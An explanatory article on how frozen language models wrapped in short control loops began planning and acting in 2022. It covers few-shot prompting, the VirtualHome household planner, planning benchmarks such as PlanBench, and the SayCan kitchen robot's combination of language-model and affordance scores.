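# Agency from prompting: how thin wrappers turned language models into acting systems in 2022

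## From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. During 2022, several research groups and a few programmers working alone got such models to act. Their systems planned chores in a simulated house, picked a robot's next movement, sent sums to a calculator and clicked through web pages. Most of these systems used a language model that nobody had trained for the task. Instead, the builders wrote a fairly short program around the model, called a wrapper (also known as a scaffold or harness). The wrapper gives the model a description of the situation, reads an action from the model's reply, carries it out and reports the result.

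Whether that counts as agency depends on the definition. As a working definition, an agent chooses actions based on a goal and adjusts them in response to what happens.

### Prediction, prompts and exemplars

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text so far, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, write as

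$$p(W) = \prod_{j=0}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

where $w_{<j}$ stands for everything before $w_j$. Treat each word as one token for simplicity. If a model gives "open" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, and then gives "fridge" 0.4 after "open", the phrase "open fridge" has a probability of 0.2.

Builders can use the model's probabilities in two ways. They can generate text by drawing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. Or they can score candidate phrases by supplying several and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. Most of the 2022 systems generated text, but SayCan, the kitchen robot system of Ahn and colleagues, scored candidate phrases.

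A base model has had only this prediction training. Many models also go through instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with good responses. The best-known base model of the period was OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Until then, getting good results on a new task usually required fine-tuning, which meant adjusting the weights to fit thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task into the input text, called the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only an instruction. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general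 knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up, though GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned models on many other tests.

The worked examples in such a prompt are few-shot exemplars, and a model whose weights nobody changes while building or running a system is a frozen model. An invented prompt shows how the two combine to produce a plan:

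```
Task: Make toast
Step 1: Walk to kitchen
Step 2: Put bread in toaster
Step 3: Switch on toaster

Task: Water the plant
Step 1:
```

A likely continuation is another list in the same format: "Walk to kitchen", "Fill watering can", "Pour water on plant". The prompt contains no explicit request for a plan, but documents that begin this way usually go on to list the steps, so a model that predicts text well will list them too. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) prompted models this way with a single example task, and only the larger models produced plausible household plans.

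It is unclear how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and they thought the answer might vary by task. For household chores, recognition seems more likely because people have often written instructions for tasks such as making breakfast.

A language model can write a plan that a robot cannot carry out. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model may reply, "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", which is sensible advice for a person but useless to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot operate one. The model has no access to the room, the robot's abilities or the effects of its own replies, so something else has to supply that information.

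### Policies, and two ways to train one

An acting system chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to an action or to a probability for each possible action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and the context $c_t$ is the full record of observations $o$ and actions $a$ up to that point, $(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.

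This formula resembles the one for a language model. Both give probabilities for the next item in a sequence, given all the earlier items. If someone writes the observations and actions out as words, the context becomes a prompt and the language model becomes a policy, at least formally. It may not be a good policy, because it gives high probability to actions that would plausibly come next in a text, and those need not be the actions that reach the goal.

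Before 2022, researchers mostly got good policies by training them, in one of two ways. The first is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as adjusting the policy's parameters to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's in the same states. The learner needs no reward and no practice in the environment, but it is brittle, according to *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019). A small mistake takes the learner into a situation the expert never encountered, where the recordings offer no guidance, and further mistakes follow.

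The second way is reinforcement learning (RL). The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more, without ever being shown the right action. The reward often arrives only at the end of a long task, which makes it hard to determine which of the many actions led to it. Learning can therefore take a great deal of trial and error, and on a physical robot each trial takes time and sometimes damages hardware.

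Prediction training is a kind of imitation, since a base model learns to continue human text as humans did. But the model copies web pages and books, some of which describe people doing things, while a cloned policy copies actions recorded in the environment where it will work, in the format that environment accepts.

In 2020 and 2021, few people seem to have expected that looser kind of imitation to be enough. Brown and colleagues themselves wrote in their limitations section that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, may eventually have to take actions in pursuit of goals, not just predict. They thought scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, and suggested fine-tuning with RL as one remedy.

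In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues took roughly that route in *WebGPT*, giving GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and had to reply with one of a small set of commands, such as running a search, following a link, quoting a passage or finishing. They wrote that a model with only language pre-training could not use this browser because it does not know the format of valid commands. So they collected about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the browser, and about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the recordings, trained a second model to predict the judgements, and used its predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning (RL). The best system drew 64 answers from the model trained by imitation and kept the one with the highest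 predicted rating. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Adding RL to this procedure brought no significant gain.

In hindsight, the stated obstacle looks minor. A prompt can explain a command format in a few lines, and Nakano and colleagues credited pre-training with much of the rest, namely reading comprehension and writing answers. Their data also improved the quality of the answers, so a prompt would not have replaced all of it. Still, their system had most of what the 2022 systems would use: a situation described in text, a fixed list of commands, and a loop.

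Other groups trained on a similar or larger scale. ALFWorld is a text-based game in which a player does chores in a simulated household. Yao and colleagues report that BUTLER, an imitation-learning agent for the game, learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. For WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the imitation learner used 1,012 human-annotated trajectories, and a version with reinforcement learning added 10,587 training instructions. When agents were trained on this much data, a prompt with one or two worked examples was an odd thing to try.

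### The wrapper loop

In its smallest form a wrapper needs seven lines:

```
history = instructions + exemplars + task
repeat up to N times:
    text = model(history)
    action = parse(text)
    if action is "done": stop
    observation = execute(action)
    history = history + action + observation
```

Suppose the task is to put milk on the table in a simulated house. The history contains a few instructions, one worked example and the task, and ends with the word "Action:". The model continues with "open fridge" but doesn't stop there. If left running, it would also make up a likely observation, which should come from the simulator instead. The parser therefore keeps only the first line and checks it against the commands the simulator accepts.

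The program then sends "open fridge" to the simulator, which opens the fridge and returns a sentence saying that the fridge is open and contains milk and eggs. The last line of the loop appends the action and that sentence to the history. On the next turn, the model receives the whole history again, and because it now mentions milk, "take milk" has become a likely continuation.

The model did not change between those two turns. Its weights are frozen and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the growing history is the system's only memory and its only way of adjusting to events. If the fridge had been empty, the history would have recorded that, and another action, perhaps looking in the pantry, would have become more probable.

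Each line of the loop also contains decisions that a person made in advance: which commands exist, how much of the world each observation describes, and what happens when the parser finds no valid command. Nakano and colleagues ignored invalid commands but counted them against the limit on actions. The 2022 systems filled in the lines differently, and some left one out. The planner of Huang and colleagues has no `execute` line inside its loop. It adds each chosen step to the prompt and moves on to the next, so its plan cannot respond to an empty fridge, and by the working definition above it has only half of agency. Ahn and colleagues do execute each step, but their language model never receives a description of the result. Instead, separately trained affordance functions take in the state of the kitchen and estimate how likely each of the robot's skills is to succeed.

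### Tools, agents and the question of 2022

The `execute` line corresponds to an older distinction in the debate over AI risk. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AI from agent AI. Both work out a good action, but a tool AI presents it to a human, who then decides, while an agent AI takes the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore.

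Language models first looked like tools in this sense. Brown and colleagues listed benefits of GPT-3 that included completing code and prose, helping with grammar and answering questions. All of these produce text that a person may or may not act on. That fitted Karnofsky's expectation that tools ought to be "our default picture" of how advanced AI would work, an expectation that the forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisited eleven years later. The writer Gwern had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, reasoning that agents would outcompete tools.

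In Karnofsky's account, a tool could easily be turned into an agent. He pointed out that when a program computes its answer as a separate step, its makers can choose whether it then displays the answer or carries it out. In a wrapper, that choice takes one line of code. But his account fits language models badly in another respect. He assumed that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, whereas GPT-3 calculates which text is likely to come next. When the steps it writes serve a goal, that goal must come from something other than a maximising calculation.

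There are two possible explanations for how so little code can turn a predictor into an actor. Perhaps a model that predicts human text well enough has already absorbed most of what acting requires, and the wrapper only makes it usable. Or perhaps other people supplied the agency by writing the exemplars, choosing the commands and training the robot's skills, and their work is easy to overlook because the loop is so short. The answer depends on what each system's builders had to provide, which varied a good deal.

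The evidence comes from projects that appeared in 2022, starting with the household planner of Huang and colleagues in January and SayCan in April. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), published in May, describes a system that routes questions to calculators and databases. The robot systems Inner Monologue and Code as Policies followed between July and September. Natbot, a script that drives a web browser with GPT-3, also appeared in September. ReAct, which mixes written reasoning with actions, came out in October. LangChain, a software library that packages the pattern for other programmers, began the same month.

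## GPT-3 and Codex plan household chores, January 2022

The earliest of the 2022 systems only planned actions, whereas most of the others also carried them out. Huang and colleagues tested whether a frozen language model could break a chore such as "make breakfast" into steps that an agent in a simulated house could carry out. They used several models, mainly GPT-3 and Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code.

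### The simulated house

The simulator, VirtualHome, runs short programs in which each line combines one of 42 atomic actions, such as "walk", "open" or "grab", with the objects involved. One person's program for "Relax on sofa" has the agent walk to the living room, walk to the television, find it, find the sofa, sit down, turn to the television and watch it.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had already written 2,821 such entries, covering 292 tasks. Huang and colleagues picked 88 tasks at random for testing and kept the other 204 as demonstrations. The language model received only the name of each test task, and some names were vague ("Decorate it", "Entertain"). The researchers also wrote an English template for every atomic action, so that the model could work with phrases like "walk to living room" instead of the simulator's syntax.

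The simplest version of the planner uses a one-example prompt, like the one for making toast above, and the model writes the whole plan at once. These plans usually read well, but the simulator can rarely execute them. The model may write "I first walk to the bedroom" instead of "walk to bedroom", or "open TV" instead of "switch on TV". "Microwave the chocolate milk" matches neither an action nor an object in VirtualHome.

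### Translating each step

The full method corrects the plan while the model is writing it:

1. Find the demonstration whose name is most similar to the new task, and put it in the prompt with its plan. For "Apply lotion" the match was "Shave".
2. Sample one or more candidate phrases for the next step from the planning model.
3. Compare every candidate with all 47,522 action steps that VirtualHome accepts, and choose the accepted step with the best score.
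4. Add that step to the prompt, in the simulator's wording, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop at a step limit, when more than half the samples are empty, or when the best score falls below a threshold.

A smaller frozen language model, Sentence-RoBERTa, makes the comparisons. It turns a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a direction in space, and phrases with similar meanings get similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the match, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score of a candidate phrase $\hat a$ against an accepted step $a$ is

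$$\cos\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(\hat a_j \mid \text{prompt}, \hat a_{<j})$$

where $f$ gives the embedding, $n$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, and $\beta$ is a weight, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.3. The second term is the mean log probability of the candidate's tokens under the planning model. It is never positive, and it sits closer to zero for likelier phrases. Taking the mean keeps long phrases from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

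Suppose the task is "Get glass of milk", the plan so far is "Walk to kitchen", and the planning model produces two candidates. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate phrase | Closest accepted step | Cosine | Mean log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go to the refrigerator" | walk to fridge | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
| "grab some milk" | grab milk | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 |

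"Walk to fridge" scores highest and goes into the prompt. Cosine similarity alone would have selected "grab milk", and the plan would have failed if the milk was in a closed fridge. The formula has no term for the state of the fridge, so the right order comes entirely from the planning model's estimate of which step people usually write next.

### Executability against correctness

The researchers measured both executability and correctness, because a program that just has the agent wander round the house will run without errors but won't complete the task. Executability is the share of plans that VirtualHome can parse and run without breaking its rules, such as opening a fridge before taking milk out. They averaged this over the 88 tasks and seven simulated homes. For correctness, ten human annotators read the plans and judged, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task.

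| Source of the plans | Executable | Correct, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, raw | 39.40% | 29.25% |
| Codex 12B, raw | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, translated | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 175B, raw | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 66.07% | 64.92% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

Raw GPT-3 scored eight points higher on correctness than people did, but the people worked under tighter constraints. They had to build their programs in a graphical interface with a fixed vocabulary, and VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects the tasks call for. GPT-3 could generate any text. The gap may also be due to chance, since the standard errors were 6.4 points for GPT-3 and 5.4 for people.

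Translation made far more plans executable but lowered both models' correctness by 10 to 12 points. Those drops are not large relative to the standard errors, but the sample plans show how translation can lose meaning. In GPT-3's translated plan for "Put on your shoes", the agent finds the shoes, turns to them, points at them and washes them. Huang and colleagues found two common causes of error. The translation step handled compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and plans sometimes stopped early because no accepted step was close enough to what the planning model had written.

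The executability figures for small models can be misleading. GPT-2 had five times the executability of raw GPT-3, mostly because it repeated the example in its prompt instead of planning the new task. A person had written that example to run in VirtualHome, so copies of it ran too. GPT-2's plans were also shorter, with about four steps compared to nearly ten for GPT-3, so there were fewer chances to break a rule.

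Huang and colleagues report that larger models had this problem less, but their samples show that GPT-3 still had it. One of the fixed examples was "Read book", in which the agent walks to the home office, picks up a novel, sits on a chair and reads. Raw GPT-3's plan for "Decorate it" repeats those steps exactly and adds "Decorate it" at the end.

### How much the wrapper contributed

Without translation to accepted steps, Codex's score fell from 78.57% to 31.49% and GPT-3's from 73.05% to 36.04%. With a fixed example in place of the matched one, Codex scored 50.86% and GPT-3 60.82%. When translation waited until the whole plan was finished, Codex scored 55.19% and GPT-3 40.10%. Replacing the embedding model with averaged word vectors, an older and cruder technique, brought both models down to about 47%, while swapping one modern embedding model for another made little difference.

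The table includes a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which scored slightly below translated GPT-3 on executability and about the same on correctness. The fine-tuned model had less than a tenth as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Still, a frozen model with a good wrapper could at least match a smaller one trained on the simulator's programs.

The label "zero-shot" in the paper's title is therefore loose. Every prompt contained a worked example, which makes it one-shot in Brown and colleagues' terms. In the full method, that example was the closest match among 204 tasks that people had programmed for the same simulator, and Huang and colleagues call it "weak supervision". "Zero-shot" is accurate in a narrower sense, because nobody adjusted the planning model's weights for household tasks and the test tasks were not among the demonstrations.

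### Planning without acting

The planner received no information about the house, including which objects were in it. Huang and colleagues compare it to the Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote their programs for an imagined home. The method assumed one object of each kind, which rules out a task like stacking two plates to the right of a cup. The planner got no feedback either, since the simulator ran only finished plans. The researchers also assumed that some low-level controller would carry out the movements needed for an action like "grab cup".

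Such a system plans without acting, and later researchers used it as one component of an agent. In *Plan, Eliminate, and Track*, Wu, Min and colleagues (2023) borrowed the technique of prompting with similar examples to get a list of sub-tasks for ALFWorld, the text-based household game. They then trained a separate policy by imitation to choose the actions, arguing that an agent could not directly execute sub-tasks like those of Huang and colleagues. SayCan applied similar household knowledge on a real robot three months after the VirtualHome study.

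Whether this counts as planning is harder to settle. Subbarao Kambhampati's classical automated planning group at Arizona State University has pursued this question the most. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguished knowing which actions exist, and what each requires and changes, from ordering them to reach the goal without one step undoing another. Web text supplies plenty of the first kind of knowledge, and in everyday tasks the ordering is often trivial or the standard of success is loose. They added that human judges tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt even if nobody could execute it.

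The VirtualHome results partly support them. Annotators approved 78% of raw GPT-3's plans, but the simulator could run only 8%. Much of that gap came from wording. Once the wrapper had fixed the wording, nearly three-quarters of the plans satisfied the simulator's rules about which steps must come before others. GPT-3 could order the steps of familiar chores, but the study could not show whether it was working out the order or recalling it.

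### PlanBench and later tests

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark designed to separate the two. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research in which a hand must rearrange stacks of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time and never a block with another on top. The prompt states all the rules, so general knowledge of the world should help little, and a program checks each plan, which rules out lenient judging. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words or random strings but leaves the problems otherwise identical. A classical planner solves both versions equally well.

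On 600 problems with three to five blocks, the original GPT-3 produced 6 correct plans, or 1%, when given one worked example. An instruction-tuned version solved 6.8%. GPT-4, which Valmeekam and colleagues tested in 2023, solved 34.3%, but only 4.3% with misleading names. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score to about 20%. Because GPT-3 scored so low on such a simple puzzle, recall better explains most of what it did in VirtualHome. However, these scores came from a single attempt with no feedback. Results improved when Valmeekam and colleagues had a plan checker report errors to the model and asked it to try again. A classical planner could also repair the model's drafts faster than it could repair random plans.

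Scores rose sharply with models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested one such model, OpenAI's o1-preview. They believed its abilities came from reinforcement learning on these chains. It solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, against 62.6% for the best conventional language model. It also solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, on which no conventional model had reached 5%. On longer problems, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the standard and disguised sets, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

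In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, with 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245, while the best classical planner they ran solves 234. GPT-5 solves 205 and GPT-3.5 solves none. When every name is replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solves 231, but GPT-5 drops to 152. The models need far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over its predecessors probably comes from training aimed at reasoning. If so, text prediction alone does not explain the improvement, and it does not support the stronger reading of the 2022 result, that a base model could already plan.

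Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in the quality of plans. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), they report that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a widely used classical planner, had trouble at around 25. Beyond a certain size, though, Gemini began to fail unpredictably.

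The dispute about recall continues in work on disguised names. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the remaining drops in performance as confirmation that models exploit world knowledge and do not search symbolically. That conclusion seems too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. In those four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were disguised.

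In other recent tests, models still depend heavily on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the relations in Blocksworld a few at a time without changing the problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% when no relations were renamed to 40.0% when all were. The model attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the current state.

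## SayCan puts a language model in charge of a kitchen robot, April 2022

Three months after the VirtualHome study, which took place entirely in simulation, Ahn and colleagues connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm and had it fetch drinks, throw away cans and look for sponges in an office kitchen. The robot could already carry out short commands such as "pick up the apple", and the language model helped decide which command should come next.

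The April 2022 version of the SayCan paper used FLAN, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The better-known results come from the August version, which replaced FLAN with PaLM, a larger base model.

### Scoring a menu of skills

Every skill in the robot's library has three parts. A policy moves the robot, a short English label describes the skill, and an affordance function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. When someone gives the robot an instruction, the system does the following:

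1. It puts the instruction into a prompt written as a dialogue, in which a person asks the robot how it would do something and the robot answers with a numbered list of steps.
2. For each skill, it gets the probability the language model gives to that skill's label as the next item in the list.
3. For each skill, it calculates the affordance from the current state of the robot and the kitchen.
4. It multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.
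5. It adds that skill's label to the list and returns to step 2, stopping when "done" has the highest product.

In symbols, the skill chosen at step $n$ is

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_0}, \ldots, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}})$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of skills, $\ell_\pi$ is a skill's label, $i$ is the instruction, $s_n$ is the current state, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor is the affordance and the second comes from the language model.

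Multiplying them makes sense under two assumptions. The first, that a failed skill brings the task no closer to completion, is usually close enough to true. The second is that a successful skill helps with exactly the probability the language model gives its label. This is much more doubtful, because the model estimates how likely the label's words are to come next, which depends on their phrasing as well as on whether the action would help. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a label, or writing "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores. Prompts whose examples were all about apples also skewed the scores for apples.

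Scoring removes the translation step that Huang and colleagues needed. The language model only ranks labels that people have written, so it can't suggest a vacuum cleaner if no skill has that label. But the system has to score every skill at every step. That was manageable in the kitchen, where 15 objects and five locations gave around fifty options. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 possible pairs of actions and objects. *CAPE* (2022), which tried SayCan there as a baseline, called scoring them all intractable and cut the list to at most 1,500 skills per step. *LLM-Planner* (2022) adapted SayCan to ALFRED, another household simulator, and shortened the list by revealing in advance which objects were present. Even with that advantage, SayCan called the language model far more often than a system that writes out a plan.

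### The spilled drink

Suppose a person says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is across the room from a sponge and can't see it. The affordance scores would outweigh the language model's scores here, as they do in a case the paper includes.

| Skill label | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
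| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

With the language model's scores alone, the robot would reach for a sponge that isn't in front of it. After each score is multiplied by the skill's estimated chance of success, "find a sponge" scores well above the other options. The robot drives to the sponge, and "find a sponge" is added to the prompt as step 1.

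On the next round, the prompt contains "find a sponge", and the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.80. The sponge is now in front of the camera, so the skill's affordance might be 0.90, for a product of 0.72. A separate rule stops the robot from repeating a skill it has just completed. The robot picks up the sponge, brings it to the person and stops, the sequence Ahn and colleagues report for this request.

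The affordance provides the information about the surroundings that the VirtualHome planner lacked, so the same instruction can lead to different actions depending on where the robot is and what it can see. The complete system therefore meets the working definition of agency to some degree.

### Learned and hand-set affordances

The affordances for picking things up came from reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the expected reward is roughly the probability of success. If the robot would succeed in seven out of ten attempts from its current state, the value should be about 0.7.

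They learned these values with temporal-difference learning. For a state $s$ and a movement $a$, the function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the reward still to come. After each movement in training, the algorithm shifts $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a^*$ is the policy's next movement, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. A reward at the end of a successful attempt thus gradually raises the estimates for the moments before it. To score a skill, SayCan takes the value $v$ of the best movement available in the current state.

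The raw values did not behave like probabilities. They bottomed out at about 0.2 when a pick was impossible and reached about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers rescaled them:

$$p_{\text{pick}} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here "clamp" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the spilled-drink example, a raw value of 0.23 for the unseen sponge would give the affordance of 0.10.

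The researchers set the remaining affordances by hand, as an appendix to the paper explains. Navigation skills get a score that falls with distance and reaches zero at 100 metres, so nearly every destination in an office kitchen scores above 0.9. The system also has the locations of objects in advance, so "find a sponge" involves no searching. Putting something down always scores 1.0, because the researchers found that the language model reliably placed an object only after picking it up. "Done" always scores 0.1, which is low enough that the robot normally keeps going but high enough to end the task when no other skill is feasible.

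If the robot tries to pick up a can and drops it, the prompt still lists "pick up the coke can" as a completed step, and the fixed score of 1.0 can't rule out putting down a can the robot isn't holding. The paper acknowledges that the system does not easily recover when a skill fails after receiving a high score. Its successor, Inner Monologue, reported such failures to the language model.

An affordance also doesn't indicate whether an action is a good idea. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) presented the fixed list of skills as a safety benefit, since the language model can only choose among responses that people selected beforehand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave them some credit for the feasibility check, but objected in *What's wrong with Google's new robot* that it covers whether the robot can do something, not whether it should. He is right about the formula,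 though in this kitchen the short list of skills limited the possible damage. That protection would weaken as the list grew.

### Results on 101 instructions

The researchers tested the robot on 101 instructions in a real office kitchen and in a mock version of it where the robot had learned its skills. Some instructions named a single skill, such as going to the table. Others used a vaguer noun or verb ("bring me a fruit"), were given when the task was already partly done, or called for several objects. Fifteen came from crowd workers and people in the office kitchen. The people in the kitchen knew what the robot could do, so the test included few requests wholly outside its abilities.

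Three people judged each plan, and three watched each execution. A plan counted as successful if at least two of them thought its skills would fulfil the instruction, and an execution counted if at least two thought the robot had done the task. With PaLM in the mock kitchen, the system planned 84% of the instructions correctly and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the reported figures were 81% for planning and 60% for execution, although the results for the separate groups of instructions imply slightly lower totals of about 79% and 58%.

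Planning therefore held up well outside the training kitchen, but execution got worse. Execution also lagged behind planning on long tasks. On the 15 instructions that needed the most steps, PaLM-SayCan planned 73% correctly and executed 47%, so about a third of the good plans failed when the robot tried them. Small error rates are enough to cause this, because they compound over many steps. Fetching two objects takes about eight skills, and if each works 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 66% of the time.

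The April results with FLAN show more about how the system handled language. FLAN-SayCan correctly planned all 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, such as "move the rice chips to the far counter". It correctly planned 80% of those with a vaguer verb ("restock the rice chips") and 60% of those with a vaguer noun ("bring me something to eat"). Putting known steps in order was apparently easier than working out what the person meant. The system also had trouble with negation, such as a request for something that isn't a fruit, and with descriptions such as "sugary drink". On long tasks, most failures happened because the language model chose "done" too early, typically after delivering one of two objects.

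Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances, both for FLAN, which failed on about 30 instructions, and for PaLM, which failed on about 16. Replacing only the language model should have reduced its share of the errors, so these percentages are probably rough.

### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In the "free writing" versions, the language model writes its own steps and an embedding model matches them to skills, much as in the VirtualHome planner. These versions cannot use affordances.

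| System | Planned | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM with affordances | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM without affordances | 67% | – |
| PaLM, free writing | 74% | – |
| FLAN with affordances | 70% | 61% |
| FLAN without affordances | 38% | – |
| FLAN, free writing | 43% | – |
| Robot skills alone, raw instruction | – | 0% |
| Robot skills alone, closest known command | – | 9% |

Affordances added 32 points to FLAN's planning score but only 17 to PaLM's. PaLM without affordances did nearly as well as FLAN with them. A better text predictor seems to suggest fewer steps that need correcting, perhaps because it is more likely to put finding an object before picking it up.

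The free-writing version of PaLM scored within ten points of the full system, a difference of about ten instructions. Affordances therefore look less important than the paper's headline suggests, at least for planning in a kitchen where most requested objects are available. They mattered more when the robot's starting state varied. On 11 such instructions, such as those that began with the can already in the robot's hand, FLAN planned 64% correctly with affordances, 18% without them and none with free writing.

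Free writing can also lose part of the request. A user who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover. The language model wrote the reasonable step "find a drink", but the system matched this step to the closest available skill, "find a coke can", even though the request hinted that the drink should be healthy. Scoring avoids this problem because the language model ranks each specific drink with the whole request still in the prompt.

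The researchers also tested the robot without a language model to break up requests. When they passed each instruction straight to the policy that moved the arm, which had learned a fixed set of commands, it failed every time. Matching each instruction to the most similar known command or sequence of commands succeeded on 60% of the single-skill requests and none of the others, for 9% overall. These policies had not been trained on open-ended requests, so the result shows that they needed something to interpret instructions, but not whether a robot trained on such requests could have managed without a language model.

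The prompt also made a large difference. It contained 17 worked examples, which Ahn and colleagues chose using a text-only simulator that supplied made-up affordances for 50 instructions. FLAN produced a complete plan for 10% of the instructions with no examples, 64% with one, and 88% with all 17. Much of the early gain came from learning when to stop, since FLAN got about half of the plans right with no examples if they didn't have to end in "done".

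### The robot underneath

SayCan's language model needed no further training, but the robot's skills took a lot of work. The researchers proposed 551 skills across seven families and 17 objects. The April evaluation used only skills for going somewhere, finding something, picking it up and putting it down. Opening drawers, for example, was not yet reliable enough to include in long tasks.

Over 11 months, operators wearing virtual-reality headsets guided ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own with policies they had already learned. The researchers kept the 12,000 successful attempts, about 4%, added them to the demonstrations, and trained the policies by behavioural cloning.

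Those cloned policies moved the arm when the robot picked things up, because they succeeded more often than the policies trained by reinforcement learning. The value functions from reinforcement learning only scored the picks. These functions learned first from simulated demonstrations and then through practice, in a simulator whose images another neural network had made more realistic. Training ran for about 100 hours, with 3,000 processors collecting attempts and another 3,000 calculating the learning targets. A conventional route planner handled navigation, and a scripted motion put objects down.

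People remained involved throughout. Supervisors reset the scene by hand when necessary, and three raters watched videos of the robot's attempts to decide whether each had succeeded. The raters also marked attempts that were unsafe or impossible so that the researchers could exclude them. Over about a year, the team ran 366 evaluations of candidate models on real robots, beginning with a single command in April 2021.

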